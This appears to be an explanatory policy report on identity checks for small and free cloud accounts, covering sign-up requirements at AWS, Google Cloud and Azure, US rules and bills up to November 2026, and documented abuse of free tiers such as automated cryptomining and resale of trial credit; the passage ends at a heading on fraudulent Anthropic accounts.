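# Should individual developers and small cloud accounts face identity checks?

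## What is a small cloud account, and what must its holder show today?

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure own large numbers of computers and rent them out over the internet. Their basic product is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which is rented computing, storage or networking on which customers run software of their choice. Anyone can open an account online, often within minutes, and the large providers give new customers some free computing. A student who wants a few dollars' worth for a course project fills in the same form as a fraudster who wants a thousand such accounts, so the provider has to decide how much proof to ask for without knowing which is which. Asking for a passport would take some of the student's time and privacy and might send them elsewhere, but asking only for an email address would let the fraudster open all thousand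 accounts by using a different address for each.

In most countries, the law requires banks to establish who a customer is before or while serving them. This duty is called know-your-customer (KYC), and a US proposal of 2024 would extend a version of it to IaaS providers. Such checks are relevant to AI policy for two reasons. Rented machines are useful for spam, fraud, cryptocurrency mining and attacks on other computers. Developers can also rent the enormous amount of computing needed to train a large AI model, so an unidentified customer might train a dangerous model unseen. The concern about training applies to very heavy users, but a rule for all cloud accounts would also cover a student with a small account unless it included a floor. A floor is a level of use, spending or risk below which the provider need not check anyone's identity.

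An identity check uses documents or trusted records to tie an account to a real person or firm. Confirming that an email address, phone number or payment card works is not enough. Providers use the term more loosely, and often say they are "verifying identity" when they are only testing a card.

### The kinds of small account

A small account belongs to a person or small firm and runs on free allowances, credits or modest payments. The smallest arrangement is the free tier, a standing allowance of services at no charge. Google Cloud's free tier has no end date and includes one very small virtual machine (a slice of a physical computer that behaves like a whole one), which can run all month in one of three US regions. Microsoft's *Build in the cloud with an Azure account* lists 750 free hours a month for new customers on each of three small machine types for a year. No month is longer than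 744 hours, so a customer can run one machine of each type continuously, but must move to a paying account within 30 days to keep them.

A trial credit is a one-off sum that a new customer can spend on cloud services, usually for a limited time. The three largest Western providers currently offer $200 to $300, on different terms.

| Provider | Trial credit | Time to use it | What the provider asks for at sign-up |
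|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $100 at sign-up, up to $100 more for trying out services | 6 months on the free plan | An existing login or email address, a name and contact details; a payment method only in some cases |
| Google Cloud | $300 | 90 days | A card or other payment method; in some countries, verification of a bank account |
| Microsoft | $200 | 30 days | A phone number, a non-prepaid card and a Microsoft or GitHub account |

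Once the credit runs out, the customer can switch to pay-as-you-go, where the provider charges only for what the customer uses and requires no advance commitment. AWS now lets new paying customers set a monthly spending limit of $20 or more for each project, and it pauses the project when spending reaches that limit, according to Help Net Security's *AWS’s new sign-up gives accounts spend caps, email invites, and agent-set permissions* (2026). A customer who sets a $50 limit and uses $32 of services pays $32 plus taxes.

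Startup credit programmes give selected young companies much more credit than an ordinary trial does. AWS Activate, for example, offers up to $100,000. These accounts are small only in the sense that small companies hold them, and they may provide more computing than a mid-sized firm buys with its own money.

All three providers limit the ordinary trial to one per customer. AWS refuses it to anyone who has or has had an account, Google Cloud refuses it to anyone who has already taken the trial or paid for its services, and Microsoft allows one free account with credit per new customer. These limits work only if the sign-up steps let the provider recognise someone who has signed up before. Without the limits, a person who opened a thousand trials could get up to $200,000 in credit at AWS or Azure, or $300,000 at Google.

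### What each check proves

An email address is the least that a provider can ask for. The provider can send a code to confirm that the applicant can read that inbox, but this doesn't show who the applicant is, and one person can open many inboxes for free. Signing in through Google or GitHub is a little better if the login has years of ordinary activity, but a new login adds almost nothing to the email address.

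An applicant who verifies a phone number proves that they can receive a message or call on it. Numbers usually cost money, and some countries require SIM card buyers to register, so this step is trivial for someone who needs one account but a real, though perhaps small, expense for someone who needs a thousand.

When an applicant provides a payment card, the cloud provider places a small temporary hold on it, typically a dollar or less, and the bank's approval shows that the card is live. The bank will normally have done its own KYC on the cardholder, and the provider relies on that check without seeing it. This works only if the applicant is the cardholder. A thief with a stolen card number can pass the same test, at least until the owner or the bank notices. Prepaid cards are weaker evidence of identity because people can often buy them without much identification, which is presumably why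 Microsoft refuses them. Microsoft says only that the phone and card together show that account holders are "real people and not bots".

The next step up is to require an identity document and a selfie. The applicant photographs a passport, identity card or driving licence and then their own face, and software compares the two pictures. Better systems add a liveness test, which checks that the camera is seeing a living person and not a photograph or mask. If these checks work, the provider has a legal name and good reason to think the document's holder took part in the sign-up. It still cannot know who will use the account next week, because people can lend accounts, sell them or open them for someone else.

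Only firms can show company records. An entry in an official register shows that a company exists and often who its directors are, but anyone can copy the company's name and number from it, so the provider also needs evidence that the applicant acts for the company. For an individual developer, who has no such records, the document and selfie are the last step and the only one that counts as an identity check in the sense above.

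### What a new customer supplies today

None of the three large providers lists that step among its ordinary requirements for a trial, and AWS, which ordinarily required a card from new customers, has recently begun asking for less. In its new sign-up procedure, the applicant chooses a Google, GitHub, Apple or Amazon login, enters a name, confirms the email address with a code, sets a password and types in contact details. AWS "might" also request payment information, in some cases to verify identity, but it tells customers that most of them need no payment method.

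AWS does not publicly describe any step in which it checks the name or address against an outside record. It may well run undisclosed automated fraud checks, and its reservation about "some cases" suggests that it does. AWS probably asks an applicant who looks suspicious for a card, but one who looks ordinary can sign up with an email address and a plausible name. AWS allows only one personal profile, called a Builder ID, per email address, but that limit alone does not stop a person with several addresses from creating several profiles.

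The new procedure is quick by design. Micah Walter, a solutions architect at AWS, tried it with his Google account, and Help Net Security reports that his project was ready within seconds. He then asked an AI coding agent to build a small web service, and a few minutes later anyone on the internet could call it. AWS is introducing the procedure gradually and only for new customers, so some applicants will still go through the older one.

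AWS requires even less of developers who want to follow its workshops. IT Brief New Zealand describes free practice environments that they can use without their own AWS account or a credit card. Each environment lasts eight hours, after which AWS deletes it and everything in it, and a user can request one a week. AWS limits the harm a user can do by limiting the time, and more or less does without checking who the user is.

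Google Cloud asks for more. The applicant must supply a card or other payment method that stays valid throughout the trial, which Google says it uses to verify identity, reduce fraud and create the account. Microsoft's *Troubleshoot issues when you sign up for a new account*, an older support guide, has applicants enter personal details, verify by phone, verify by card and then accept the agreement. Microsoft's *Azure free account terms & conditions* also require customers to provide reasonable documentation of how they use the services if the company requests it, and allow Microsoft to suspend them if it believes the purpose is prohibited. A provider may care more about how customers use the services than about their names.

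### What the account can do before anyone knows its holder

A new account of this kind gives its holder the use of a low-powered computer on the internet. AWS's *Track your Free Tier usage for Amazon EC2* lists six machine types that free accounts opened since July 2025 can use on EC2, the AWS service for renting machines. All six are small, and none has a GPU, the kind of chip that does most of the computation in AI training. The holder can give such a machine a public internet address, according to AWS's *Compare sign-up options*. That is enough to host a website or to send unwanted traffic to other people's machines.

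For AI training, the important limit is the quota, a provider's cap on the resources an account may use. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* lists default quotas for the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, a separate European edition of the service, in virtual processors, AWS's measure of machine size. A new account there may run 5 virtual processors on standard machines in each region, but 0 on machines with GPUs (the G and P families) or Amazon's own AI chips. Some older evidence suggests that ordinary AWS accounts also start at 0 for at least some GPU machines. In *Unable to create an Windows-server 2022 instance with instance type G4dn.xlarge*, a thread on AWS's help forum, a customer who had opened an account a few hours earlier could not start a G-family machine and was told that the default limit for that family is 0. A guide for researchers by TU Delft ICT Innovation,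 a group at the Dutch technical university, also has users request an increase after finding their G-family quota at zero.

On those defaults, the fraudster with a thousand accounts could run 5,000 virtual processors in a single region, enough to send a lot of spam or guess a lot of passwords. He could not run any GPUs, because each account's default GPU quota is zero. To get any, he would have to ask for a higher quota or build up a history of use, since AWS also raises quotas automatically as a customer uses more. Either way, the provider has a second chance to check the account, and by then it can see how the account has been used.

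Google explicitly bars trial customers of Google Cloud from adding GPUs to a machine, requesting a quota increase or mining cryptocurrency. The GPU ban ends when the customer upgrades to a paid account, and the upgrade need not involve any document, because Google already holds a payment method. Microsoft advertises access to all Azure services with its free account and mentions no ban on GPUs, though a quota could still keep a new customer from using one.

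AWS free accounts can use some AI services. The list AWS publishes for its new sign-up includes SageMaker, a service for building and training machine-learning models, and Bedrock, which lets customers query models that other companies have trained. Querying a model calls for different safeguards than renting a computer to run one's own software. According to the same list, free accounts cannot buy Capacity Blocks, which are advance reservations of the GPU machines that a serious training run needs.

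Developers measure a training run by its total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Rented AI computing is usually measured in H100-hours, where one H100-hour is an hour's use of one Nvidia H100, a GPU built for data centres. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ in an hour. Real training jobs keep the chip only partly busy, and at 40% of its peak an H100-hour yields about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Google's trial rules don't allow its $300 credit to be spent on H100 time. If they did, at an assumed price of $3 an hour, the credit would buy 100 H100-hours, or about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is enough to adapt an existing model of modest size to a new task, but a tiny fraction of what it takes to train a leading model.

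### Providers that ask for more

Some smaller providers, by contrast, check identity documents. Flow Swiss, a Swiss cloud company with a free trial, requires a photograph of a passport, identity card or driving licence and a matching selfie. The company explains in *Why We Rely on KYC* that text-message codes and card details used to be sufficient but now barely hinder fraudsters, and that it wanted to keep the free trial without opening it to abuse. It expects the check to reduce attacks and spam from its machines, though one of its founders admits that the extra step might deter some interested users. Flow Swiss gives no figures for fraud before and after the change or for lost customers, so these claims rest on its own judgement. Its claim about text-message codes and cards still deserves some weight, because the company had a commercial reason to keep the easier sign-up if it had been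 working.

Hetzner, a much larger German hosting company popular with individual developers, has adopted a similar check through iDenfy, a Lithuanian firm that sells identity verification. According to The Paypers, a trade publication that reported iDenfy's announcement, the customer submits a government document and a selfie with a liveness test, software compares the document with more than 3,000 known types, and specialists review irregular cases. The automated check replaces a multi-step manual registration process, so it may be quicker for some honest customers. iDenfy claims 99.8% accuracy, but that figure is of little use without separate rates for impostors who get through and honest people who are turned away. It is also unclear from the announcement whether Hetzner checks every new customer or only those it has doubts about, which is the main thing a student would need to know.

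Cloudfleet, a cloud platform with a free tier, asks for less. On 29 May 2026 it began requiring a billing address and a payment method from every account, old or new. Before that, its staff verified accounts by hand when needed. The company argues that free and unverified machines attract mining, spam and automated attacks, which leave honest users with worse service and slower support. It also cites European rules on cybersecurity and sanctions, and the customer data it now stores. It concedes that the change makes the platform less quick to try, and says it held off for longer than other providers for that reason. Cloudfleet overstates what a card and an address can prove when it says the new details confirm who is behind an account. They are roughly what Google asks of a trial customer, and they would not satisfy Flow Swiss.

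Within a few months in 2026, Cloudfleet started requiring payment details for its free tier and AWS stopped requiring them from most newcomers. One plausible explanation is that AWS now has less need for a card. Before July 2025, a new AWS customer who went past the free limits received a bill, and a card gave AWS some assurance that it would be paid. AWS says customers on the current free plan cannot go past the limits, so there is no bill to leave unpaid, and the most AWS can lose directly on one account is the credit and the free services. A spending limit does not protect people from spam or attacks sent from free machines, which is the harm Cloudfleet and Flow Swiss say they are trying to prevent.

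## Which laws and proposed rules reach small accounts?

AWS could stop asking most newcomers for a card because US law doesn't require a cloud provider to verify an ordinary customer's identity. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would require this, even for free accounts, but the department appears never to have finalized it. Some other countries, including India, Russia and China, already require hosting or cloud companies to identify customers. US rules matter most for the accounts described so far because AWS, Google and Microsoft are American companies.

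### A proposal with no floor

*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule from the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would require every US provider of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to write and follow a customer identification program (CIP). A CIP is a know-your-customer (KYC) procedure that sets out what the provider collects from customers, how it verifies the foreign ones and how it stores the records.

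BIS's definition of an IaaS product includes "complimentary or 'trial' offerings", and the proposal sets no minimum spend, machine size or length of use. Google's free virtual machine and a $200 Azure trial would both count. Someone who only queries a model through Amazon's Bedrock is probably outside the definition, because they aren't running their own software. But BIS reads the definition broadly and says it also covers proxy services and content delivery networks (which store copies of websites close to their visitors).

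It is less clear whether the proposed rule covers the free practice environments that AWS offers for its workshops. The rule's duties apply to an "account", which it defines as a formal business relationship with recorded transactions, and workshop users don't need an AWS account. AWS could argue that these environments fall outside the rule, though BIS could reply that the rule also covers free offerings.

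BIS included free accounts because it was worried about hacking. It describes foreign attackers who rent American servers, use them to steal data or spy, and move to new ones before investigators can trace them. These servers can be small and cheap, so a spending floor would exempt many of the accounts BIS wants to trace. This is a reasonable argument for having no floor in a rule against hacking, but a much weaker one in a rule about AI training, because a small account can't do much training.

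The duty would apply to any US person or company that offers IaaS, including US firms that resell another provider's machines. Foreign subsidiaries of US providers would be exempt. The rule would also not cover a foreign company such as Flow Swiss unless it resold a US provider's services. In that case, the US provider would have to make sure the reseller had its own CIP.

### What the provider would collect

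The provider would record a customer's name, address, email address, phone number and means of payment. For an individual, "address" means a street address and the places from which they will use the service. The provider would also log the IP addresses from which the customer uses or administers the account, and the date and time of each access.

Most of this is ordinary sign-up information. Companies that answered the department's earlier questions said providers normally require an email address and a payment method, although requirements vary. But AWS now opens most free accounts without taking payment details, and the proposal doesn't explain what a provider should record in that case. Perhaps the provider could record nothing, since there is no payment to describe, but a cautious one might go back to asking for a card.

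BIS is also inconsistent about which customers must supply the full list. It says in its explanation of the rule that every CIP must apply the minimum data requirements to all prospective customers. But the draft regulation applies the list only to foreign customers and foreign owners, according to the text in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies. The provider would have to obtain from everyone else whatever it needs to decide whether they are US persons.

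A "US person" is a US citizen or permanent resident, an organisation formed under US law, or anyone located in the United States. An Indian student at a university in Ohio is therefore a US person for this purpose, but a student who signs up from Munich is foreign unless she is a US citizen or permanent resident.

The proposal also covers a customer's "beneficial owners", the individuals who own at least 25% of it or exercise substantial control over it. If two founders set up a small company in Delaware and one of them is a German living in Berlin with a 30% stake, the provider would have to verify the German founder's identity, even though the company is registered in the US. The company would also have to tell the provider if it later added another foreign beneficial owner.

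### Why checking foreigners may mean checking everyone

The provider would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, but not of accounts that belong only to US persons. Critics say that a provider can't tell which applicants are foreign without checking all of them, because a foreign attacker could claim to be American. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, argues that providers facing large fines and possible criminal penalties for mistakes would probably have to collect and keep information from every customer, including Americans.

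i2Coalition's members would bear the cost of the rule, so we should expect them to stress the burden. But the draft regulation supports their reading. It requires "reasonable due diligence" to establish the true identity of anyone who claims to be a US person, and it releases a US customer from the remaining duties only after the provider has confirmed that status through its verification procedures. The department had seen the problem early. In its first call for comments, the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), it asked whether a duty to verify foreigners would in practice have to apply to all customers. In 2024 it was still asking whether the proposed data would let providers tell the two groups apart.

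A provider might accept a US address, a US bank card and a connection from a US network as sufficient evidence for a low-risk account, so an American student wouldn't necessarily have to upload a passport. But a determined fraudster can fake or steal these, so a provider worried about penalties might ask everyone for documents.

### How verification would work

For foreign customers, the provider would need enough evidence to form a "reasonable belief" that it knew their true identity. It could use documents, other methods or both. Its CIP would have to name any documents it accepts and explain how it checks whether they are valid, but would only have to describe the other methods.

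The proposal therefore doesn't require the passport and selfie that Flow Swiss asks for. It also leaves open whether the large providers' weaker checks would be enough. Google could argue that a working payment card with a matching name and address gives it a reasonable belief about who the customer is, and BIS could answer that the card might be stolen. BIS had evidently not made up its mind, because it asked for comments on whether to require particular methods, such as email or payment verification, and whether to refer to the US government's technical guidelines on digital identity.

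BIS decided against making providers collect and verify national identification numbers. After reading the earlier comments, it concluded that this would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary to verify identity. A provider could still choose to ask for a passport or driving licence.

Providers would normally have to verify customers before opening their accounts, so foreigners, at least, could no longer sign up in seconds. However, each CIP would also have to describe how a customer may use an account while the check is under way, perhaps with restricted permissions or closer monitoring. This could suit small accounts. A provider might let a new foreign customer start at once on a small machine without GPUs, roughly what Google's trial already offers, and finish the identity check before lifting the restrictions.

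When verification fails, the draft would let providers apply additional monitoring instead of closing the account. This may not keep an unverified small account open indefinitely, because providers would have to report to the department how many foreign customers they had not verified, when they planned to remove those accounts and how they would stop the same people from opening new ones.

The duties also cover existing accounts, so a foreign developer who has used a free tier for years could face a check. Providers would have to keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it, even if the customer was a student who used only Google's 90-day trial. BIS says investigators need this time in case they later suspect that the account hosted an attack.

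Under a separate power, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict or prohibit accounts for people in a country if the Secretary found that a significant number of people there were using US cloud services for attacks. This could affect small foreign customers more severely than any identity check, because a hobbyist in that country could lose access even if they used very little and had fully proved their identity.

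### The power to exempt small accounts

The Secretary could exempt a provider, a foreign reseller or a "specific type of Account" from the identification rules, after consulting the defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs. In principle, the Secretary could use this power to exempt small accounts, such as free tiers without GPUs or accounts that spend less than $50 a month.

The draft bases exemptions on good security, though, not small size. The Secretary would have to find that the provider, reseller, account or customer follows "security best practices" to deter abuse. BIS says a provider would need a programme, approved by its board or senior management, to identify and respond to warning signs such as suspicious identity details or unusual activity. The Secretary would also consider whether the provider shares data with others in the industry and cooperates voluntarily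 with law enforcement. A provider that qualified would be exempt from all the CIP rules, so AWS, if approved, could presumably keep its quick sign-up for customers everywhere.

The 2024 draft gives no comparable detail about exempting types of account. In 2021 the department asked what it should consider when granting such exemptions, and whether it could exempt some types from the initial check but not from later ones. The draft answers neither question. The presidential order behind it seems to leave more room, since it says that the standards for exemptions *may* include a finding about security practices, whereas the draft says that they *will*. The department could probably exempt accounts below a certain size without a new order, but it would have to write that exemption into the final rule.

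Providers would have some discretion even without an exemption. Each customer identification program (CIP) would have to suit the provider's size, its products and their risks, so a provider could use lighter checks for a free machine than for a cluster of GPUs. It could not drop the checks entirely, because every CIP would have to meet the minimum requirements.

### What became of the proposal

I2Coalition submitted objections during the comment period, which closed on 29 April 2024. BIS expected to give providers a year to comply after it published a final rule, but there is no sign that it ever published one. AGORA's copy of the text, collected in March 2025, is still labelled "proposed". FR Tracker, an automated index of federal rules, listed no final version alongside the proposal in a February 2026 copy of its entry, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).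 This is weak evidence on its own, because an automated index can miss a match. The rule on computing access that BIS issued in November 2026 is separate and has its own docket number.

The proposal rested on two presidential orders. Executive Order 13984, of January 2021, required the department to propose identity checks for foreign cloud customers. Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, added two AI-related duties. Providers would have to report to the department when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, and make their foreign resellers verify customers too.

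President Trump revoked the second order on 20 January 2025. The first still appears to be in force. A presidential notice in the Federal Register (2026), which continued the national emergency over cyberattacks for another year, lists both orders but mentions the revocation of only the second.

Oddly, the training reports have lost their legal basis, though they would have spared small accounts. They would have covered only models that met technical conditions the department was to publish, possibly including the amount of computing used to train them. A student on a trial credit would have been far below any such threshold. The identity checks, which apply from the first free machine, still have a legal basis, and the department could in principle return to them.

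### A 2026 rule for very large customers

US export controls restricted sales of advanced AI chips to companies based in China and some other countries, but those companies could still rent the same chips from data centres elsewhere. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced an interim final rule to stop this (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). An interim final rule can take effect while the agency is still collecting comments.

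National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that suppliers need a licence to send covered chips to a data centre if they know the data centre will give a restricted company access to more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". It expected the rule to take effect on 19 November. This measure of performance is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000, and the threshold equals about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing the technology news site TechCrunch.

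At the $3 an hour assumed earlier, 750 H100s would cost $2,250 an hour, or $54,000 a day. Google's $300 trial credit would pay for eight minutes, if Google allowed people to spend it this way. The rule also concerns companies that are based in the restricted countries or have a parent company there, so it isn't aimed at individual hobbyists in those countries.

Small customers could still notice its effects. A supplier is expected to keep records of the data centre's KYC checks, including whether restricted parties own or control the centre's customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's guide, warns that if a data centre won't provide this information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. An operator may find it simplest to ask every new customer about ownership at sign-up. It could reasonably limit thorough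 checks to customers who rent many chips, unless it had reason to think that many small accounts belonged to the same company.

People can try to evade any rule with a threshold by splitting their activity to stay below it. Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* gives the example of the rule that US banks report cash transactions above $10,000. People broke up their deposits to stay below the limit, and Congress made doing so a crime. The think tank expects AI users to spread work across accounts in the same way, and says this would be cheaper and harder to spot than splitting deposits. Its argument is mainly about customers of AI labs, not people who rent computing.

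The November rule makes splitting harder in some ways. It adds up the computing that linked data centres provide, and Katten notes that it also covers customers who train models on behalf of a restricted company. Computing that a small firm rents for a Chinese client could therefore count towards the client's total. But someone has to discover the connection first, and the data centre may know little about a small firm with an ordinary account.

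The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that its export rules didn't cover the service of providing computing capacity, because the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's analysis, says BIS appears to claim wider authority in the new rule than it did before. It points out that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because the agency thought it needed Congress to grant that authority.

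### Bills in Congress

Other bills also focus on China and advanced chips. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026. According to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), the bill would let cloud providers tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. Providers could do so without asking their customers for anything new.

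Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the revised AI OVERWATCH Act would go further, permanently banning both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. Members of Congress were trying to attach parts of this and other chip bills to the annual defence bill, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding some kind of chip restrictions. The ban on remote access could affect small accounts if the final text sets no minimum amount. Even an hour on a single chip might then be illegal for a Chinese customer, and providers would want to know where people renting single chips came from. The ban wouldn't affect accounts that can't use such chips, including most free ones.

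Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects them to push for laws on the safety of the most advanced AI models, among other things, but says divided government makes the scope and timing uncertain. The safety bills it discusses put duties on the companies that develop those models. They might eventually lead to identity checks, but they don't set rules for who can open a free cloud account.

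The US measures differ mainly in where they start to apply:

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Who is covered | From what size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal: identity checks | Proposed, apparently never made final | Foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, with some enquiry into everyone else | Any size, including free tiers and trials |
| 2024 proposal: AI training reports | Proposed, but the order behind it was revoked | Foreign customers training large AI models | A technical threshold that the department was to set |
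| November 2026 rule on remote access | Interim final rule | Companies based in China and other restricted countries, or with parents there | More than about 750 H100s |
| Cloud Security Act | Bill introduced in June 2026 | Suspected misuse by foreign adversaries | No duty to check; reporting is voluntary |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, revised version | Proposed for the defence bill | Remote access from China to the most advanced chips | Depends on the type of chip; any minimum amount would depend on the final text |

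## How are free and trial accounts abused?

BIS wanted its proposed checks to cover free accounts because foreign attackers use disposable servers, but the best-documented abuse of free accounts is done for money. Free computing can be resold, so a fraudster will keep opening accounts until the provider stops him or the next account costs more to obtain than he can make from it.

Someone who abuses a free account usually has no use for the computing, so they have to turn it into cash. One way is to mine cryptocurrency, which means running calculations that help maintain a digital currency's records and receiving new coins in return. Mining on ordinary rented machines normally loses money because the rent is far more than the coins are worth, but it becomes profitable when the cloud provider is paying for the machine. The other way is to sell the computing, or whatever else the account's credit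 can buy, at a discount.

### What a miner earns from a free account

GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where developers store code, gives free users 2,000 minutes a month on machines that build and test their software. In *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions*, Morin (2022), who works for the security company Sysdig, estimated that a miner would need several thousand free accounts to earn $137. The computing used would cost a paying customer about $103,000.

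The miner therefore earns about 13 cents for every $100 of computing he takes. Morin estimates that one abused account costs GitHub $15 a month. At that rate, $103,000 covers a month's allowance for nearly 6,900 accounts, each of which earns the miner about two cents. GitHub's actual cost per account is probably lower than $15, since list prices include a profit and some of the machines might otherwise have been idle.

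A miner who makes two cents per free account can't justify spending a minute on each sign-up or buying a phone number for it, so mining this way only works if software opens the accounts. A check that cost him ten cents per account should make it unprofitable, unless coin prices rise a lot or he finds a way to get more out of each account.

### The PurpleUrchin campaign

Morin's figures come from Sysdig's investigation of a mining campaign it named PurpleUrchin and made public in October 2022. The miners used GitHub, Heroku (Salesforce's platform for running web applications) and Buddy (a service that builds and tests code). These companies don't rent out bare virtual machines as AWS does, but their customers can still run software of their choice, so someone can run a mining program instead of testing an app. Sysdig found that the miners used more than 30 GitHub accounts, 2,000 Heroku accounts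 and 900 Buddy accounts.

The campaign turned out to be much larger. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analyzed more than 250 gigabytes of data from the operation. *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* reports that the group had created more than 130,000 accounts, 100,723 of them on Heroku. Unit 42 calls the group Automated Libra, says it is based in South Africa and traces its activity back to August 2019. According to The Hacker News (2023), the group created 3 GitHub accounts in September 2022, 1,652 in October and 20,725 in November.

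At its peak in November, the group created three to five GitHub accounts a minute. At that rate, it could have opened the month's total in three to five days, so labour clearly did not limit it. GitHub required new users to solve a picture puzzle and enter an emailed code, and the group's software could do both.

The group created most of the GitHub accounts after Sysdig published its findings on 25 October, so the publicity evidently didn't deter it. Heroku closed its free plans in November, and the group may have been replacing the computing power it was about to lose, though this is only a guess based on the dates.

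Unit 42 doesn't estimate the total loss, but Morin's rates allow a rough calculation. She puts the cost of a free account on the platforms other than GitHub at $7 to $10 a month. If every GitHub and Heroku account that Unit 42 counted had used up one month's allowance, the computing would have been worth $1.0 million to $1.3 million at list prices. Microsoft and Salesforce could absorb that easily, especially over several years. The miners would have earned less than $2,000 at the same rate of 13 cents per $100.

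This is a strangely small return on three years' work. Morin suggests that the group may have been practising before moving on to more valuable coins, or preparing to take control of a minor currency by supplying most of the computing behind it. Free allowances also may not have been its main source of income, since Unit 42 found that the group opened accounts with fake or possibly stolen card details, ran up bills and never paid them. One of the largest unpaid balances it found was $190, more than a free GitHub account could cost in a year at $15 a month.

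Requiring a card can backfire, because a customer whose card is accepted can often run up a bill, and the provider may never collect it if the card was stolen.

### The free offers that providers withdrew

Other companies had been struggling with miners for some time. *Crypto miners are killing free CI*, a post by LayerCI, which offered a build service, blames the rise in cryptocurrency prices. The total value of mineable currencies rose from $190 billion in January 2020 to $2 trillion in April 2021, which LayerCI argues made attacking free tiers worth doing full time. GitLab, a rival of GitHub, restricted its free build service in September 2020, citing "usage". Travis CI, another build service, followed two months later and blamed abuse.

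Those restrictions weren't enough for GitLab. From 17 May 2021, it required a valid credit or debit card from new users who wanted free build minutes, and a week later extended the rule to new trial users (GitLab, 2021). In July it also began limiting free minutes for public projects in newly created workspaces.

GitLab's *Help Trust and Safety mitigate crypto-abuse*, a staff proposal from later that year, says that the card rule helped but that mining on the free tier was increasing again. The staff wanted to store enough card data to recognise a card shared by several abusive accounts, but nothing that identified its owner. Apparently GitLab had been checking that each card worked but couldn't easily tell how many accounts had used it. A fraudster could then open many accounts with one working card, and the card would add almost nothing to the cost of each.

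Heroku ended its free plans. iTnews' *Heroku to spin down free services* reports that the company planned to start deleting accounts from 26 October 2022 if they had been inactive for more than a year, and to stop offering free plans on 28 November. Heroku said its staff were spending "an extraordinary amount of effort" on fraud and abuse of those plans. It gave no specifics, according to TechTarget's *Heroku to end free tiers, creating platform void for devs*, which also quotes an industry analyst's view that Heroku's owner, Salesforce, was shifting its attention to its commercial product. Both explanations could be true. Heroku had unknowingly given 100,723 accounts to a single group, so it had good reason to complain about fraud, but it might have tolerated the fraud if free users had been more important to its business.

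These companies limited their free offers, required a payment card for them or closed them, rather than checking every free user's identity. This may well be cheaper for the provider, but closing a free plan takes it away from students as well as cryptocurrency miners.

The published detail on mining is several years old and comes mainly from build services and application platforms. It doesn't show how much mining happens on trials at AWS, Google Cloud or Azure. Google bans GPUs and mining during its trial, which suggests it at least expects people to try mining.

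### Reselling trial credit

In mid-2026, Okta, which sells sign-in software, described a much more profitable use of free accounts. It found more than half a dozen advertisements for services selling cheap access to AI models. One service, Poison Claude, sells access to Anthropic's Claude models. It says it pools AWS accounts that hold the $100 sign-up credit, spends the credit on Claude through Bedrock, and charges customers 5% to 15% of the official price.

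If Poison Claude sells all of that credit, each account brings in $5 to $15, or twice as much if it also earns the second $100 that AWS offers for trying out services. This is at least 250 times the two cents that a miner would get from a free GitHub account. The reseller earns so much more because his customers want what the credit buys, whereas mining wastes nearly all of the credit's value.

The higher return also changes which checks deter abuse. A miner who earns two cents can't pay for a phone number, but a reseller who earns $15 might buy an existing account and still profit. Poison Claude says it buys accounts.

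The service's operators accidentally left open a status page that showed 881 users, 872 of them active. Okta doesn't say how many AWS accounts served them. The claim about bonus credits comes from the service's own advertising, and a seller using stolen accounts might prefer to tell customers he was using up spare credit. Okta calls it only "probable" that fraudulent registration supplied the access.

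The evidence about a second service, Ecomagent, is weaker. Ecomagent claims to use startup credits, which can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, so one approved application could be worth more than a thousand ordinary trials. A sample response on its website carried a label typical of Google's cloud, but Okta didn't find that label when it tested the service.

These cases involve cloud accounts, although the people who buy the access query a model rather than rent a machine. AWS can't tell at sign-up whether a new customer will spend the credit on Bedrock or on virtual machines, so an identity check at sign-up would cover both uses.

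Automated sign-ups are also a problem for companies that don't rent out computing. Between June 2023 and July 2026, Okta counted more than 105,000 attempts by likely bots to register at an AI video company with a free trial. The attempts, about 93 a day, came from only 251 internet addresses. Okta doesn't say how many succeeded.

### Fraudulent accounts at Anthropic

The largest published counts of fraudulent accounts in 2026 come from Anthropic. People used these accounts to query a model, not to rent machines, so the counts are only indirect evidence about cloud accounts. But they show how many disposable accounts a determined organisation can keep running.

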